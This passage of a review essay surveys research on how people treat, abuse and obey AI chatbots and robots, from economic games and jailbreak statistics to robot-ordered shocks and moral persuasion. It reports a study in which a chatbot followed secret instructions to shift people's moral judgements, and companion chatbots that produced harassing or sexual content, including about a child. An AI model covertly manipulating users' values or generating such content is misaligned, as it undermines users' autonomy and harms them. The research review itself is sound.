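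In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. They were part of 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human. Being left out of agreements explained only about 29 percent of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals that included them. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds.

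This looks like exploitation, but the direct test was inconclusive. Godazgar and colleagues predicted that people would keep more points in two-player deals with an AI than with a human. The estimated difference was 0.18 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.39. People may have made low offers without contempt for the AI, because they expected a calculating machine to accept them. The experiment also did not measure guilt.

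In some groups, the instructions said that the AI was bargaining on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.15 per round for these representatives and £0.16 for independent AIs, though the study could not rule out a modest effect. Participants apparently gave less to the AI even when they had reason to think a person would lose money, which suggests that people don't treat machines worse only because nobody loses anything. However, participants may have forgotten about that person, who never appeared on the screen.

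### Why the obedience studies caused more distress

Unlike the virtual Learner, the partners in these economic games never cried out. Many video games also hide their victims' suffering, but those that show it can disturb even experienced players, as an interactive torture scene in *Grand Theft Auto V* did. When suffering isn't shown, people have to rely more on what they believe about the victim, which could explain why Japanese and American players felt differently about the same silent program.

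Money also made a difference. Sharing with the AI in the Trust game cost 60 cents, while the London volunteers lost nothing by waiting before a shock or repeating a question. A little concern could be enough to make someone hesitate before giving a shock, but not enough to make them give up a reward.

Justification alone does not explain why the two sets of findings differ, because the obedience experiments also gave participants a respectable purpose and many still became distressed. But justification may have reduced their distress. In the 2018 virtual study, students who had first written about the value of science reported a smaller rise in stress than the others. Similarly, players who attacked the torture camp felt less guilt than those who defended it.

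The participants also differed in how much practice they had. The London volunteers met the Learner only once, while Grizzard's participants played the same game day after day. Many regular players also have years of experience with characters whose deaths have no real consequences.

Finally, the London study recorded bodily reactions, while the video-game experiments on guilt relied on what players reported. A player who reports no guilt may still have reacted physically. Knowing that a character is unreal can also weaken a bodily reaction without removing it. In an experiment that Hartmann describes, an aggressive outburst from a virtual character caused substantial stress, but one from a real person caused much more.

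## Insulting and mistreating AI characters

Users of one early chatbot regularly called it stupid, though they lacked the excuses people have in violent games, which give players a reason to kill, and in economic games, which pay people for being selfish.

The chatbot Jabberwacky went online in 1997 purely for entertainment and built its replies from what earlier users had typed. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter analysed 146 of its conversations from a single day in November 2004. Users called it a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself, and one demanded its name and called it a "liar slave". Fourteen conversations were mainly about hard-core sex, although the program had no information about sex and its replies steered toward other topics. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) concluded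 that people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a human being.

De Angeli and Carpenter listed the 147 verbs, nouns and adjectives that users typed most often, and about a tenth of them were offensive. The best-known figure from this work, that 10 percent of the language was abusive, misstates that result. Times Higher Education reported it as 10 percent of the words people used. The most common swear word appeared 70 times in more than 5,000 messages. The paper does not give the share of messages that were abusive.

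De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users were asserting their rank over a machine, as a master does over a slave, and that insults were normal in this setting rather than a sign of antisocial character. Privacy may have mattered as much. In a small earlier study, people who had to hand in their chat logs were less abusive. Jabberwacky also provoked some insults by claiming to be human, accusing users of being robots and sometimes answering taunts in kind.

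### How common abuse is now

Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that nobody knows how often people insult voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The companies do not release recordings, so researchers write the insults themselves and record the assistant's replies, or ask people to rate such exchanges. Neither method shows what owners say at home.

There is more evidence on text chatbots. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. About 5 percent of users' messages were flagged by either a list of hostile phrases or an automatic filter for harmful content, but many of these were requests for offensive jokes or stories and were not aimed at the chatbot. After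 checking samples, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90 percent of messages mistreated the chatbot. Attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, known as jailbreaks, made up 0.35 percent of all messages, and pressure for sexual content another 0.32 percent, so insults and threats can account for only a small part of the mistreatment.

The estimate could be much too low. A researcher read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found that four should have been. If that sample were typical, mistreatment, broadly defined to include requests for harmful content, would be many times more common than 0.90 percent. The visitors may also have behaved differently from ordinary users, because they had come to test the models.

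Shao and colleagues found that 0.9 percent of the Claude conversations they analysed from 2026 were rude. The match with the older figure is a coincidence, because the new figure is based on the tone of whole conversations and the older one on single messages, most of which were not insults. Together they make it unlikely that open insults are routine in ordinary work with a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about voice assistants or companions.

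In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of conversations with AI companions. They extracted the text of more than 30,000 screenshots that users posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums for companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. A filter found extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content in 27 percent of them. Users choose to post what is shocking or funny, so this cannot be the rate in private conversations.

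Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful talk, but their counts only partly support this. In the first turn shown, 827 users and 679 chatbots produced harassing language. Over the next three turns, more chatbots than users began doing so. A screenshot also begins wherever the user cropped it, so it may leave out whatever started the exchange.

### Different reasons for the same words

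A user who types "I'll kill you" to a chatbot may be writing a horror story, testing the safety filter, venting after a useless answer or trying to enjoy a character's fear. Only the last is cruel, and a program that searches for hostile words cannot distinguish it from the others. The filter that Chu and colleagues used correctly flagged as violent a user's announcement that he had murdered the chatbot's entire family, but the violence occurred only within a story.

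Testing is the easiest motive to recognise because it tends to come at the start of a conversation. In the Arena data, jailbreaks and other attempts at coercion appeared in 1.14 percent of opening messages but only 0.53 percent of second messages. Many users had pasted in text written by someone else, since 6,403 flagged jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts. These users may have no feelings about the character. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) even describes users who praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks.

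Hostile language becomes more common as a conversation goes on, as expected if frustration builds up. Among Arena conversations with at least twelve user messages, the phrase list flagged insults, threats and swearing in 0.53 percent of second messages and 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. Many of these flags were false alarms, though, and long role-plays may produce more of them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, messages from exchanges that drew complaints were slightly more toxic than other messages in the Arena data, but not in a second collection of chats.

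Playful insults are common. Lima and Morisseau point to the many free add-ons that make Alexa tease, roast or belch at its owner, and suggest that some people insult assistants in the same spirit, perhaps to feel more at ease with them. Reddit users also treated the harmful companion chats mostly as entertainment. Humour was the largest theme in their replies, and it appeared even in replies to a chatbot's sexual fantasy about a child, so a joking tone does not mean the content is harmless.

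Sexual role-play need not involve mistreatment. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) cites surveys in which up to 19 percent of American adults had used AI for romance or sex. Chu and colleagues estimated that AI companions played along with 60 to 70 percent of extreme sexual or violent messages and rarely refused, although the model that classified the replies agreed with human coders only 61 percent of the time. Scenes in which the user forces a character who refuses are more plausibly abuse, but even these may be fantasies that the user would never want to act out.

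The remaining motive is cruelty, meaning enjoyment of the character's apparent suffering. Chat logs don't record enjoyment, so researchers would have to ask users about their motives to learn how many are cruel. De Angeli told Times Higher Education that fun did not entirely explain the abuse of Jabberwacky, and that some users seemed to feel that machines threatened humanity and needed to be put in their place. Others treated the program with compassion, as a new friend.

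### How onlookers react

Watching a robot being hurt is easier to study than hurting one. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three 35-second videos. In one, a man broke the legs off a spider-like robot, one at a time. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid.

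| Measure (average) | Spider-like | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger about the two robots that walked upright, and software that read their faces through a webcam detected the most anger for the two-legged one. Yang and colleagues think its eeriness strengthened the urge to protect it. But the study cannot separate the effect of the robot's shape from the effect of the kind of attack, because the videos differed in both. Kicking a walking robot looks like bullying, whereas removing a spider robot's legs one by one could look like an engineering test, and several viewers thought it was one.

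Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed written answers from what appears to be the same group of viewers, so their findings are not independent confirmation. Those who saw the spider-like robot mostly wrote about machines and property. Those who saw the upright robots often criticised the attackers instead, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

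These were reactions to strangers' behaviour on video. Even if a humanlike shape makes onlookers angry about the kicking, it may do nothing to restrain the person doing it. All 20 participants in Eindhoven gave the maximum shock to a robot with an expressive face.

### Whether abuse carries over to people

The viewer's question about the child could mean two things. Someone who bullies robots may already be likely to bully children, or bullying robots may make them more likely to bully children. Only the second is spillover, in which how someone treats artificial agents changes how they treat people.

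Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, studied 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two robots with accounts on the site, half of them abusively. The researchers then read 50 other tweets by each user, 25 from before that message and 25 from after. On average, 15 percent of the abusive users' other tweets were abusive, compared with 3 percent for the rest.

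Stable personality explains this well, since a hostile person insults robots and people alike and would insult people even without the robots. Strait and colleagues also suggest that the users may have been in a bad mood that week. Spillover fits the figures too. If personality is responsible, tweets from before and after the message to the robot should be about equally abusive. If mood is responsible, abuse should peak around that message and fall away on both sides. If spillover is responsible, the later tweets should be worse than the earlier ones. Strait and colleagues collected the tweets needed for this comparison but reported only the combined rate. Even a clear rise would have been weak evidence of spillover, because one tweet is very little practice at abuse and some outside event could have angered the user.

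The effect could also run the other way. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* distinguishes "practice", in which people treat humans as they have treated an AI, from "relief", in which shouting at a chatbot leaves them calmer with everyone else. Practice is more likely on the evidence so far, according to the paper. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?* adds that research on venting has repeatedly failed to find relief, and that acting out anger, even on a symbolic target, tends to increase later aggression. This is a reason to doubt that shouting at chatbots makes people calmer with others, but the evidence is indirect. The paper's own survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot establish causation.

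In the most direct test, *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges randomly assigned Americans with supervisory jobs to treat ChatGPT in different ways while using it to write a company's public statement and get advice on an ethical dilemma. They told some to blame the chatbot and say it should be ashamed of its answers, and others to praise it, express anger or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a required testing step for a new product. Raters scored 151 emails and found more hostility in those from the blame group than in those from the praise group (2.08 compared with 1.21), as well as more disappointment (2.78 compared with 1.61).

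This shows that how people have just talked to a chatbot can affect how they write to a person a few minutes later. But all the reported differences are between blame and praise, so the praise group may have become kinder rather than the blame group harsher. The two situations were also very similar, and people who had just followed an instruction to shame a program for poor work may have assumed that the researchers wanted the same tone with a careless employee. Finally, these people blamed the chatbot because they were told to, whereas the worry about spillover concerns people who choose to.

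Related experiments did not involve abuse. In two studies with 1,261 participants in all, Tey and colleagues found that people who had worked with an AI judged another person's work more harshly than people who thought they had worked with a human. They did so even when they believed the other person would never see the rating, which rules out the explanation that they were merely less concerned to be polite. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* examines how a bot's cooperation or selfishness affects the way people later treat each other. Someone who passes on a bot's bad treatment is responding to how the bot behaved, which is different from practising cruelty on it.

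Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* reports that researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that voice assistants were making adults ruder, though they thought children might differ. Giving orders to Alexa is not the same as abusing it, so this result is reassuring only about curtness. Lima and Morisseau compare the worry to the one about violent video games, whose effect on players' personalities researchers have since largely reassessed. The comparison is imperfect because typing an insult to a chatbot is the same act as typing one to a person, whereas pressing a button to fire a virtual gun is very different from shooting someone.

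On this evidence, a tone of voice can probably carry over for a few minutes. Nobody has shown that abusing chatbots by choice makes people treat others worse in the long run.

### Arguments for restraint

One of the main arguments against abusing artificial agents relies on spillover. Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals dulls feelings that help people treat each other well. The same argument can apply to a chatbot that feels nothing. If abusing it makes users more likely to mistreat people, and users ought not to make themselves worse in this way, they ought not to abuse it. The first premise is a factual claim, so if abuse has no such effect, the argument gives no reason to stop. If abuse brought relief, that relief would even be a reason to continue.

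Virtue ethics judges an act by the character it forms or expresses, so it offers two arguments against abusing AI characters. The first is that abuse worsens the user's character. This argument has the same weakness as Kant's, since it assumes that abuse changes the user. The second is that abuse can express bad character whether or not it affects how the user treats people. On this view, a man who spends the evening making an AI companion beg, because he enjoys what looks like terror, is being cruel that evening, even if he is gentle with everyone he meets the next day.

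But the argument covers fewer cases than people might expect. An actor who plays a torturer is not cruel, and neither is a tester who pastes in a threat to see what the model will do. A critic could add that the man with the companion, like a reader of horror stories, enjoys a fiction and knows that no one is terrified. A defender can answer that the reader usually wants the victim to escape. They then disagree about what a particular user enjoys, and an outsider may be unable to tell that from the messages.

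Public opinion seems closer to the argument about character than to concern for the agent. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans to rate the acceptability of various actions from 1 to 7. Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant averaged 2.82. Deleting a companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" averaged 4.75, on the acceptable side of the scale. If people objected to rudeness for the agent's sake, deletion should have seemed worse. But people can have good reasons to delete an app, such as cost or overuse, and it is hard to think of a good reason for constant insults.

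Even if abusing a chatbot does not change the abuser, there are two other reasons for restraint. There is a small chance that the chatbot can be hurt, and the abuse can affect people who overhear it. Lima and Morisseau think that a sexist insult to a female-voiced assistant does little to reinforce sexism if the user is alone, but that in company it can make such talk about women seem normal.

### Replies designed to discourage abuse

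In 2017 journalists found that several voice assistants gave coy or submissive answers to sexual insults. After public criticism, the companies behind them made the answers firmer. In a 2022 campaign, the beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made assistants answer insults with insults. In a 2024 campaign, Amazon Italia and the charity ActionAid released one that had Alexa explain why a comment was sexist and how verbal abuse harms women.

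Lima and Morisseau expect such lectures to backfire. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom often do the forbidden thing to reassert it, which psychologists call reactance. Their main evidence is a study in which Chinese students found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising, a very different situation from a user arguing with Alexa. Neither the campaigns' supporters nor their critics offer figures on whether abuse rose or fell.

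Apologies do not seem to calm people. In the Arena data, users were hostile after 3.16 percent of the chatbot's apologies and 1.66 percent of its other replies. Refusals were similarly associated with hostility. Chatbots apologise when something has gone wrong, so a bad answer may have caused both the apology and the hostility. The link between apologies and hostility weakened but remained when Zeng and colleagues allowed for whether the user had already been hostile. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked offered no solution. They recommend giving a better answer rather than another apology, but they have not tested that advice.

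Current models respond to abuse in different ways. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models available in July 2026 with scripted conversations in which a user asked for harmless help and became steadily more abusive. By the fifth message, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had said that it was ending the exchange in 24 of 48 conversations, usually without mentioning the insults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never did, but it objected to the user's tone in 47 conversations and stopped working on the task in most of them, while offering to help later. Grok 4.5 kept working on the task in 44.

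A chatbot can say that a conversation is over without closing it. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models actually end abusive conversations. This works immediately as protection for a system that might have experiences, whatever the user learns from it, but its value for improving users' behaviour is unknown. Guey and colleagues used scripts in place of users, so they could not observe whether anyone apologised, calmed down or opened a new chat and started again. Ending a conversation denies cruel users a victim's reaction, but it also clearly shows users who are testing the system that they have found its limit.

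### Predictions for more lifelike characters

AI companions with convincing voices, faces and memories will probably make some users gentler and others more abusive, because signs of pain discourage some people from abuse but are what others want to see. The table gives a prediction for each motive. These predictions are inferred from evidence on simulated victims, and nobody has yet tested them on current companions.

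| Why the user is abusive | Prediction for a more lifelike character | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Little change | The target is the safety rules, not the character |
| Frustration | Fewer insults, more people leaving | A hurt reaction is unpleasant, and closing the app ends it |
| Play | More abusive scenes | Better reactions make the story more entertaining |
| Sexual role-play | More of it, with no clear change in coercion | Realism adds appeal, but coercion depends on whether the character refuses |
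| Cruelty | More abuse | Visible suffering is the reward |

Realism can therefore raise the total even if it makes most people kinder. Suppose that 99 of every 100 users insult a plain chatbot in 1 percent of their messages, and that the remaining one is cruel and does so in 40 percent. If they all write equally often, 1.39 percent of messages are insults. Now suppose that a lifelike version halves the ordinary users' rate but attracts more cruel users, who become 3 in every 100. The total is then

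0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 40% ≈ 1.69%.

One chatbot can receive more abuse than another because it has different users, without any individual becoming more abusive. In the Arena data, the share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54 percent for one model to 7.21 percent for another. The models differed far more in the hostility of users' opening messages, before any reply, than in what followed, which suggests that the mix of users matters a great deal. A company that compared its lifelike companion with a rival's plain chatbot could easily mistake a difference in users for an effect of the design.

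The restraint may also wear off. If a lifelike face deters people from mistreating a character through a habitual response, the effect should shrink over weeks of use, as guilt did in people who played the same violent game for days. The restraint should last longer in users who hold back because they think the character might feel something.

If the robot videos are a guide, onlookers will probably object more as characters become more humanlike. People who abuse characters in public would then lose more respect, and some of the abuse would move to private chats, where researchers would find it harder to count.

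If insulting AI characters makes people more abusive toward other people by giving them practice, the effect should grow as the characters become more realistic, because insulting a character that looks, sounds and answers like a colleague is closer to insulting a colleague. If people who abuse agents also abuse people only because of their personality, more lifelike characters should not change how users treat other people.

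## Obeying and deferring to artificial agents

A lifelike character could also lead its user to harm someone else, by giving an order or by making the harm seem right. The virtual obedience experiments provide little evidence about whether this happens, because a human researcher gave the orders or was the authority behind the virtual characters who gave them. To find out whether people obey machines, researchers have to give a machine the Experimenter's role.

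### Commands, opinions and expertise

Someone who defers to an agent may be obeying it, conforming to it or trusting its expertise. *Neural Basis of Two Kinds of Social Influence* defines obedience as a response to a direct request from an authority, and conformity as being influenced by what other people decide, which requires no request. A nurse obeys, for example, when she gives a dose she thinks is wrong because a doctor insists. A person who trusts an agent's expertise accepts its answer because they think it probably knows better, as when a driver takes an unfamiliar road that the navigation system recommends.

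These processes should have different effects once the agent is gone. A person who only obeyed has no reason to continue when nobody is checking. Someone who agreed with a group to avoid standing out can return to their own opinion in private, but someone who was convinced will keep the new opinion. Researchers cannot distinguish these processes if they record only what people do in the agent's presence.

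### A robot that orders electric shocks

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports the closest experiment to Milgram's. Either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to give electric shocks to a learner in the next room. Participants did not know that the learner was an actor who received no shocks. To protect participants, the procedure ended at the tenth button, marked 150 volts.

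The news service Science in Poland reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot stopped at the eighth. Maj believes this is the first study to show that people will harm another person because a robot tells them to.

The result is good evidence that most people will obey a robot this far. Allowing for chance, 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. It is much weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

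√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval for the difference in obedience of about 19 percentage points either way. This formula is unreliable for small groups with rates near 100 percent, and a more suitable method gives about 21 points. The robot could therefore be a good deal less effective than the professor, or more effective. Since 18 people obeyed the professor, the difference would have been significant on a Fisher test only if 11 or fewer of the 20 people in the robot group had obeyed.

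Ending the procedure early also makes it harder to find a difference between obedience to a robot and to a human. In Grzyb and Dolinski's later experiment, 90 percent of those who only tested the learner also went to 150 volts for a human Experimenter. If nearly everyone will go that far for anybody who seems to be in charge, the test cannot show whether people would stop obeying a robot at 300 volts.

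### Robots that insist on boring work

Other researchers have avoided the ethical problem by asking for something tedious instead of harmful. In a University of Manitoba study, which the researchers describe in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), participants renamed computer files by hand. Half worked for an actor in a lab coat and half for Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Anyone who tried to quit heard a series of replies modelled on Milgram's, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Nearly half obeyed the robot to the end, although the researchers had expected people to ignore it. The actor was more effective, and participants' comments suggested that they felt an obligation to him that they did not feel to the robot.

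Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work with robots of different shapes and a remote-controlled robot. About half the participants again carried on after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect, and the researchers suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

The laboratory that ran the shock experiment also tested obedience with a tedious task, renaming files. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that 63 percent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75 percent obeyed a human. This 12-point gap would be statistically significant only with more than about 110 people in each group. The shock experiment could not rule out a gap of up to 19 points, so the two studies do not conflict, and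 people could be slightly less likely to obey a robot than a human in both.

People also did less for the robot. According to SWPS University, where the study took place, participants under the robot renamed an average of 224 files and took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 355 files and 23 seconds under the human. The two robot averages cannot both describe a typical participant, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who almost stopped working probably raised the average time per file. Even so, the lower output suggests that some participants resisted the robot by working slowly rather than by refusing.

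*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger gap. Participants searched blurred radar images for military vehicles while a coach commented on their results. They could practise for as long as they liked before a test. The coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they asked to move on, and the fourth time called it "absolutely essential". The researchers measured how long people continued after their first request.

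| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | not used | 7.8 minutes |

People practised more than twice as long for the human as for any robot. However, one woman played the coach for all the civilians and another for all the cadets, so the results for the human coach may partly reflect these two women. The experiment also had no condition without a coach, and some participants might have kept practising for several minutes anyway, so not all of the ten minutes can be counted as obedience to a robot. Unlike the people renaming files in Poland, those who stayed worked about as carefully for a robot as for a human.

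### Embarrassing requests from a virtual woman

Artificial agents have been more successful at getting people to obey when they asked for something short and embarrassing. Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, describe an experiment by Menne in which 76 percent of participants carried out all eight of a robot's embarrassing instructions and 77 percent carried out all of a human's.

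Their own experiment used a virtual human. Sixty women, nearly all psychology students, thought they were trying out a creativity test. An instructor on a large screen gave them up to 18 increasingly unpleasant tasks, including dancing like a chicken, throwing a coffee cup on the floor and saying something really insulting to the instructor. For half the women the instructor was animated, and for the rest she was an actor. Participants completed an average of 14.3 tasks for the animation and 14.4 for the actor, and reported similar stress and shame afterwards.

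A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one. The 95 percent interval is roughly 2.6 tasks either way, so a large gap is unlikely, though a modest one is possible. Participants found the actor more attractive and likeable but did not think she had more authority.

The women may have felt equal shame because they assumed that a researcher would see them dance through the webcam in the room, so the result does not prove that they felt ashamed in front of the animation. The actor's side of the call also consisted of recordings that could not respond to anything unexpected, and she may have had less influence than a person in the room. Dolinski reports an experiment with 40 people in each of four conditions in which an Experimenter's physical presence increased obedience. In Haring's first study, people also practised somewhat longer for a coach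 in the room than for one on video (15.6 minutes compared with 11.7, p = 0.054).

Across these experiments, people obey artificial authorities almost as often as human ones when the request is brief, but less often when the work is long and dull. One explanation is that refusing a single request is awkward whoever makes it, whereas staying at a boring job for another 20 minutes takes a continuing sense of obligation. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has varied only the length of the task.

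### Agreeing with an AI about right and wrong

An agent can also influence people without giving orders. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 people judged other people's moral character in private and again two weeks later among real people who disagreed with them. They changed their judgements 43 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 138 people faced a group of characters in virtual reality and conformed 28 percent of the time. It made no difference whether the researchers said that humans or AI controlled the characters.

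Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that a single AI had less influence unless it gave reasons. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. Another group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, this was an answer that most people would reject. The remaining participants heard the answers from what they thought was an AI, but was actually a hidden operator playing recordings of a robotic voice. For some of them, the voice added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

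| Source of the answers | Mean score (lower means more conformity) |
|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 |
| AI that gave reasons | 1.23 |
| AI that gave only answers | 1.56 |

The AI that gave reasons had more influence than the one that did not (d = 0.80). It did not differ significantly from the group of people (d = 0.22, p = 0.60), but a real difference remains possible. The interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, and its upper end is nearly as large as the gap between the people and the unexplained AI. The comparison is also uneven because the six people gave no reasons. A person's reasons might have had as much influence as the AI's, or more.

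Participants answered both aloud and in writing. In the group with six people, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that did not. Many people evidently agreed with the group only to avoid disapproval, which they had less reason to fear from an AI. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

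Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. The matching answers support this, but the conformity score is hard to interpret. It measures the distance from "predicted" answers, which the paper derives from the control group. If these are the answers the control group gave, a low score would mean that participants answered like people under no influence, and the ranking would be reversed. The paper also describes the script inconsistently. In the methods section, the scripted answers follow moral rules even when people die as a result, but in the discussion, the AI pushes people towards saving the greater number. The interviews fit the researchers' conclusion better. People who heard no reasons dismissed the AI as badly trained, while some who heard reasons described it as a guide.

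An AI can also influence people as a fellow listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to improve their habits. For some, a second chatbot joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Participants' attitudes shifted more when this second chatbot came to agree halfway through, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand, and less when it kept disagreeing. Because it had no authority and claimed no expertise, its effect looks like conformity. But its stated agreement also added to the case for eating well, and some participants may have responded to that.

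### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

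| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Just after the conversation, people had moved about one and a quarter points towards strictness (d = 1.58) and half a point towards leniency (d = 0.83), both large effects. Their views on how much punishment the acts deserved hardly changed.

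The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by separating the control ratings that started high from those that started low. Neither group moved during the session, so drift cannot explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started high fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. This undermines the paper's claim that the influence grew stronger with time, and leaves it unclear how much of the later difference was due to the chatbot. The main two-week comparison cannot show how much, because it combines high and low control ratings, whose drifts could cancel out.

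The control conversations were not about the acts, and five minutes of balanced discussion about them might also make people's judgements more moderate without any persuasion. The study also did not include a human persuader, so it cannot show that people are more open to moral arguments from a chatbot than from a friend.

The researchers also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. But someone could easily notice that a chatbot was arguing for leniency and still like it as much as one that talked about cats. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test. Venerina and colleagues do mention a 2023 study by Krügel et al. in which people followed moral advice from ChatGPT and underestimated its effect on them.

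### Lifelikeness, competence or the institution

Haring's more humanlike robots did not have more authority, so people probably weren't deferring to them because they seemed human. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, Nao scored 46, Baxter 27 and the vacuum cleaner less than 1, yet people practised for about as long with each. But all three used the same synthetic voice, and even Nao looks like a toy. The animated instructor's performance suggests that an agent people could mistake for a person might produce a different result.

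Physical stature does not seem to help either. Cadets did not practise longer for the six-foot Baxter, and a shorter robot did better in *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025). The robot, a service table on wheels, rolled up to 44 students with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. Students answered an average of 133 questions for a table 95 centimetres high and 81 for one of 132 centimetres. They also felt less uncomfortable with the short table. The difference in questions answered is borderline (p = 0.05). The table also did not insist, so answering was closer to a favour than to obedience. A design that makes people willing to help a machine may therefore not give it more authority.

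The evidence for perceived competence is better, at least when people are choosing what to believe. The AI that gave reasons influenced participants more than the same voice without reasons, and they described it as knowledgeable about ethics. People can also trust a machine too much. Science in Poland describes research on fire evacuation in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. Haring's participants, by contrast, complained that their coach's feedback did not help them learn, which may have weakened the robots' authority. The human coaches gave equally unhelpful feedback but kept their authority. So competence may matter more for a machine than for a person, whom people also obey out of politeness.

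The institution behind the agent could be the most important influence on obedience. Researchers put the robot in charge in a laboratory, so a participant who obeys it may be cooperating with them. When Haslam and colleagues combined Milgram's conditions, the Experimenter's legitimacy and how directly he gave orders were among the factors that predicted obedience.

The prestige of the institution seems to matter less. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, found that neither moving the shock experiment out of the university nor presenting it as marketing significantly affected obedience to a human Experimenter. The purpose of the research has had mixed effects. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, ran an online version of Milgram's task. In two studies, people continued for longer when they thought they were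 helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not replicate this. Engaged followership predicts such an effect, so the evidence for that explanation is also mixed.

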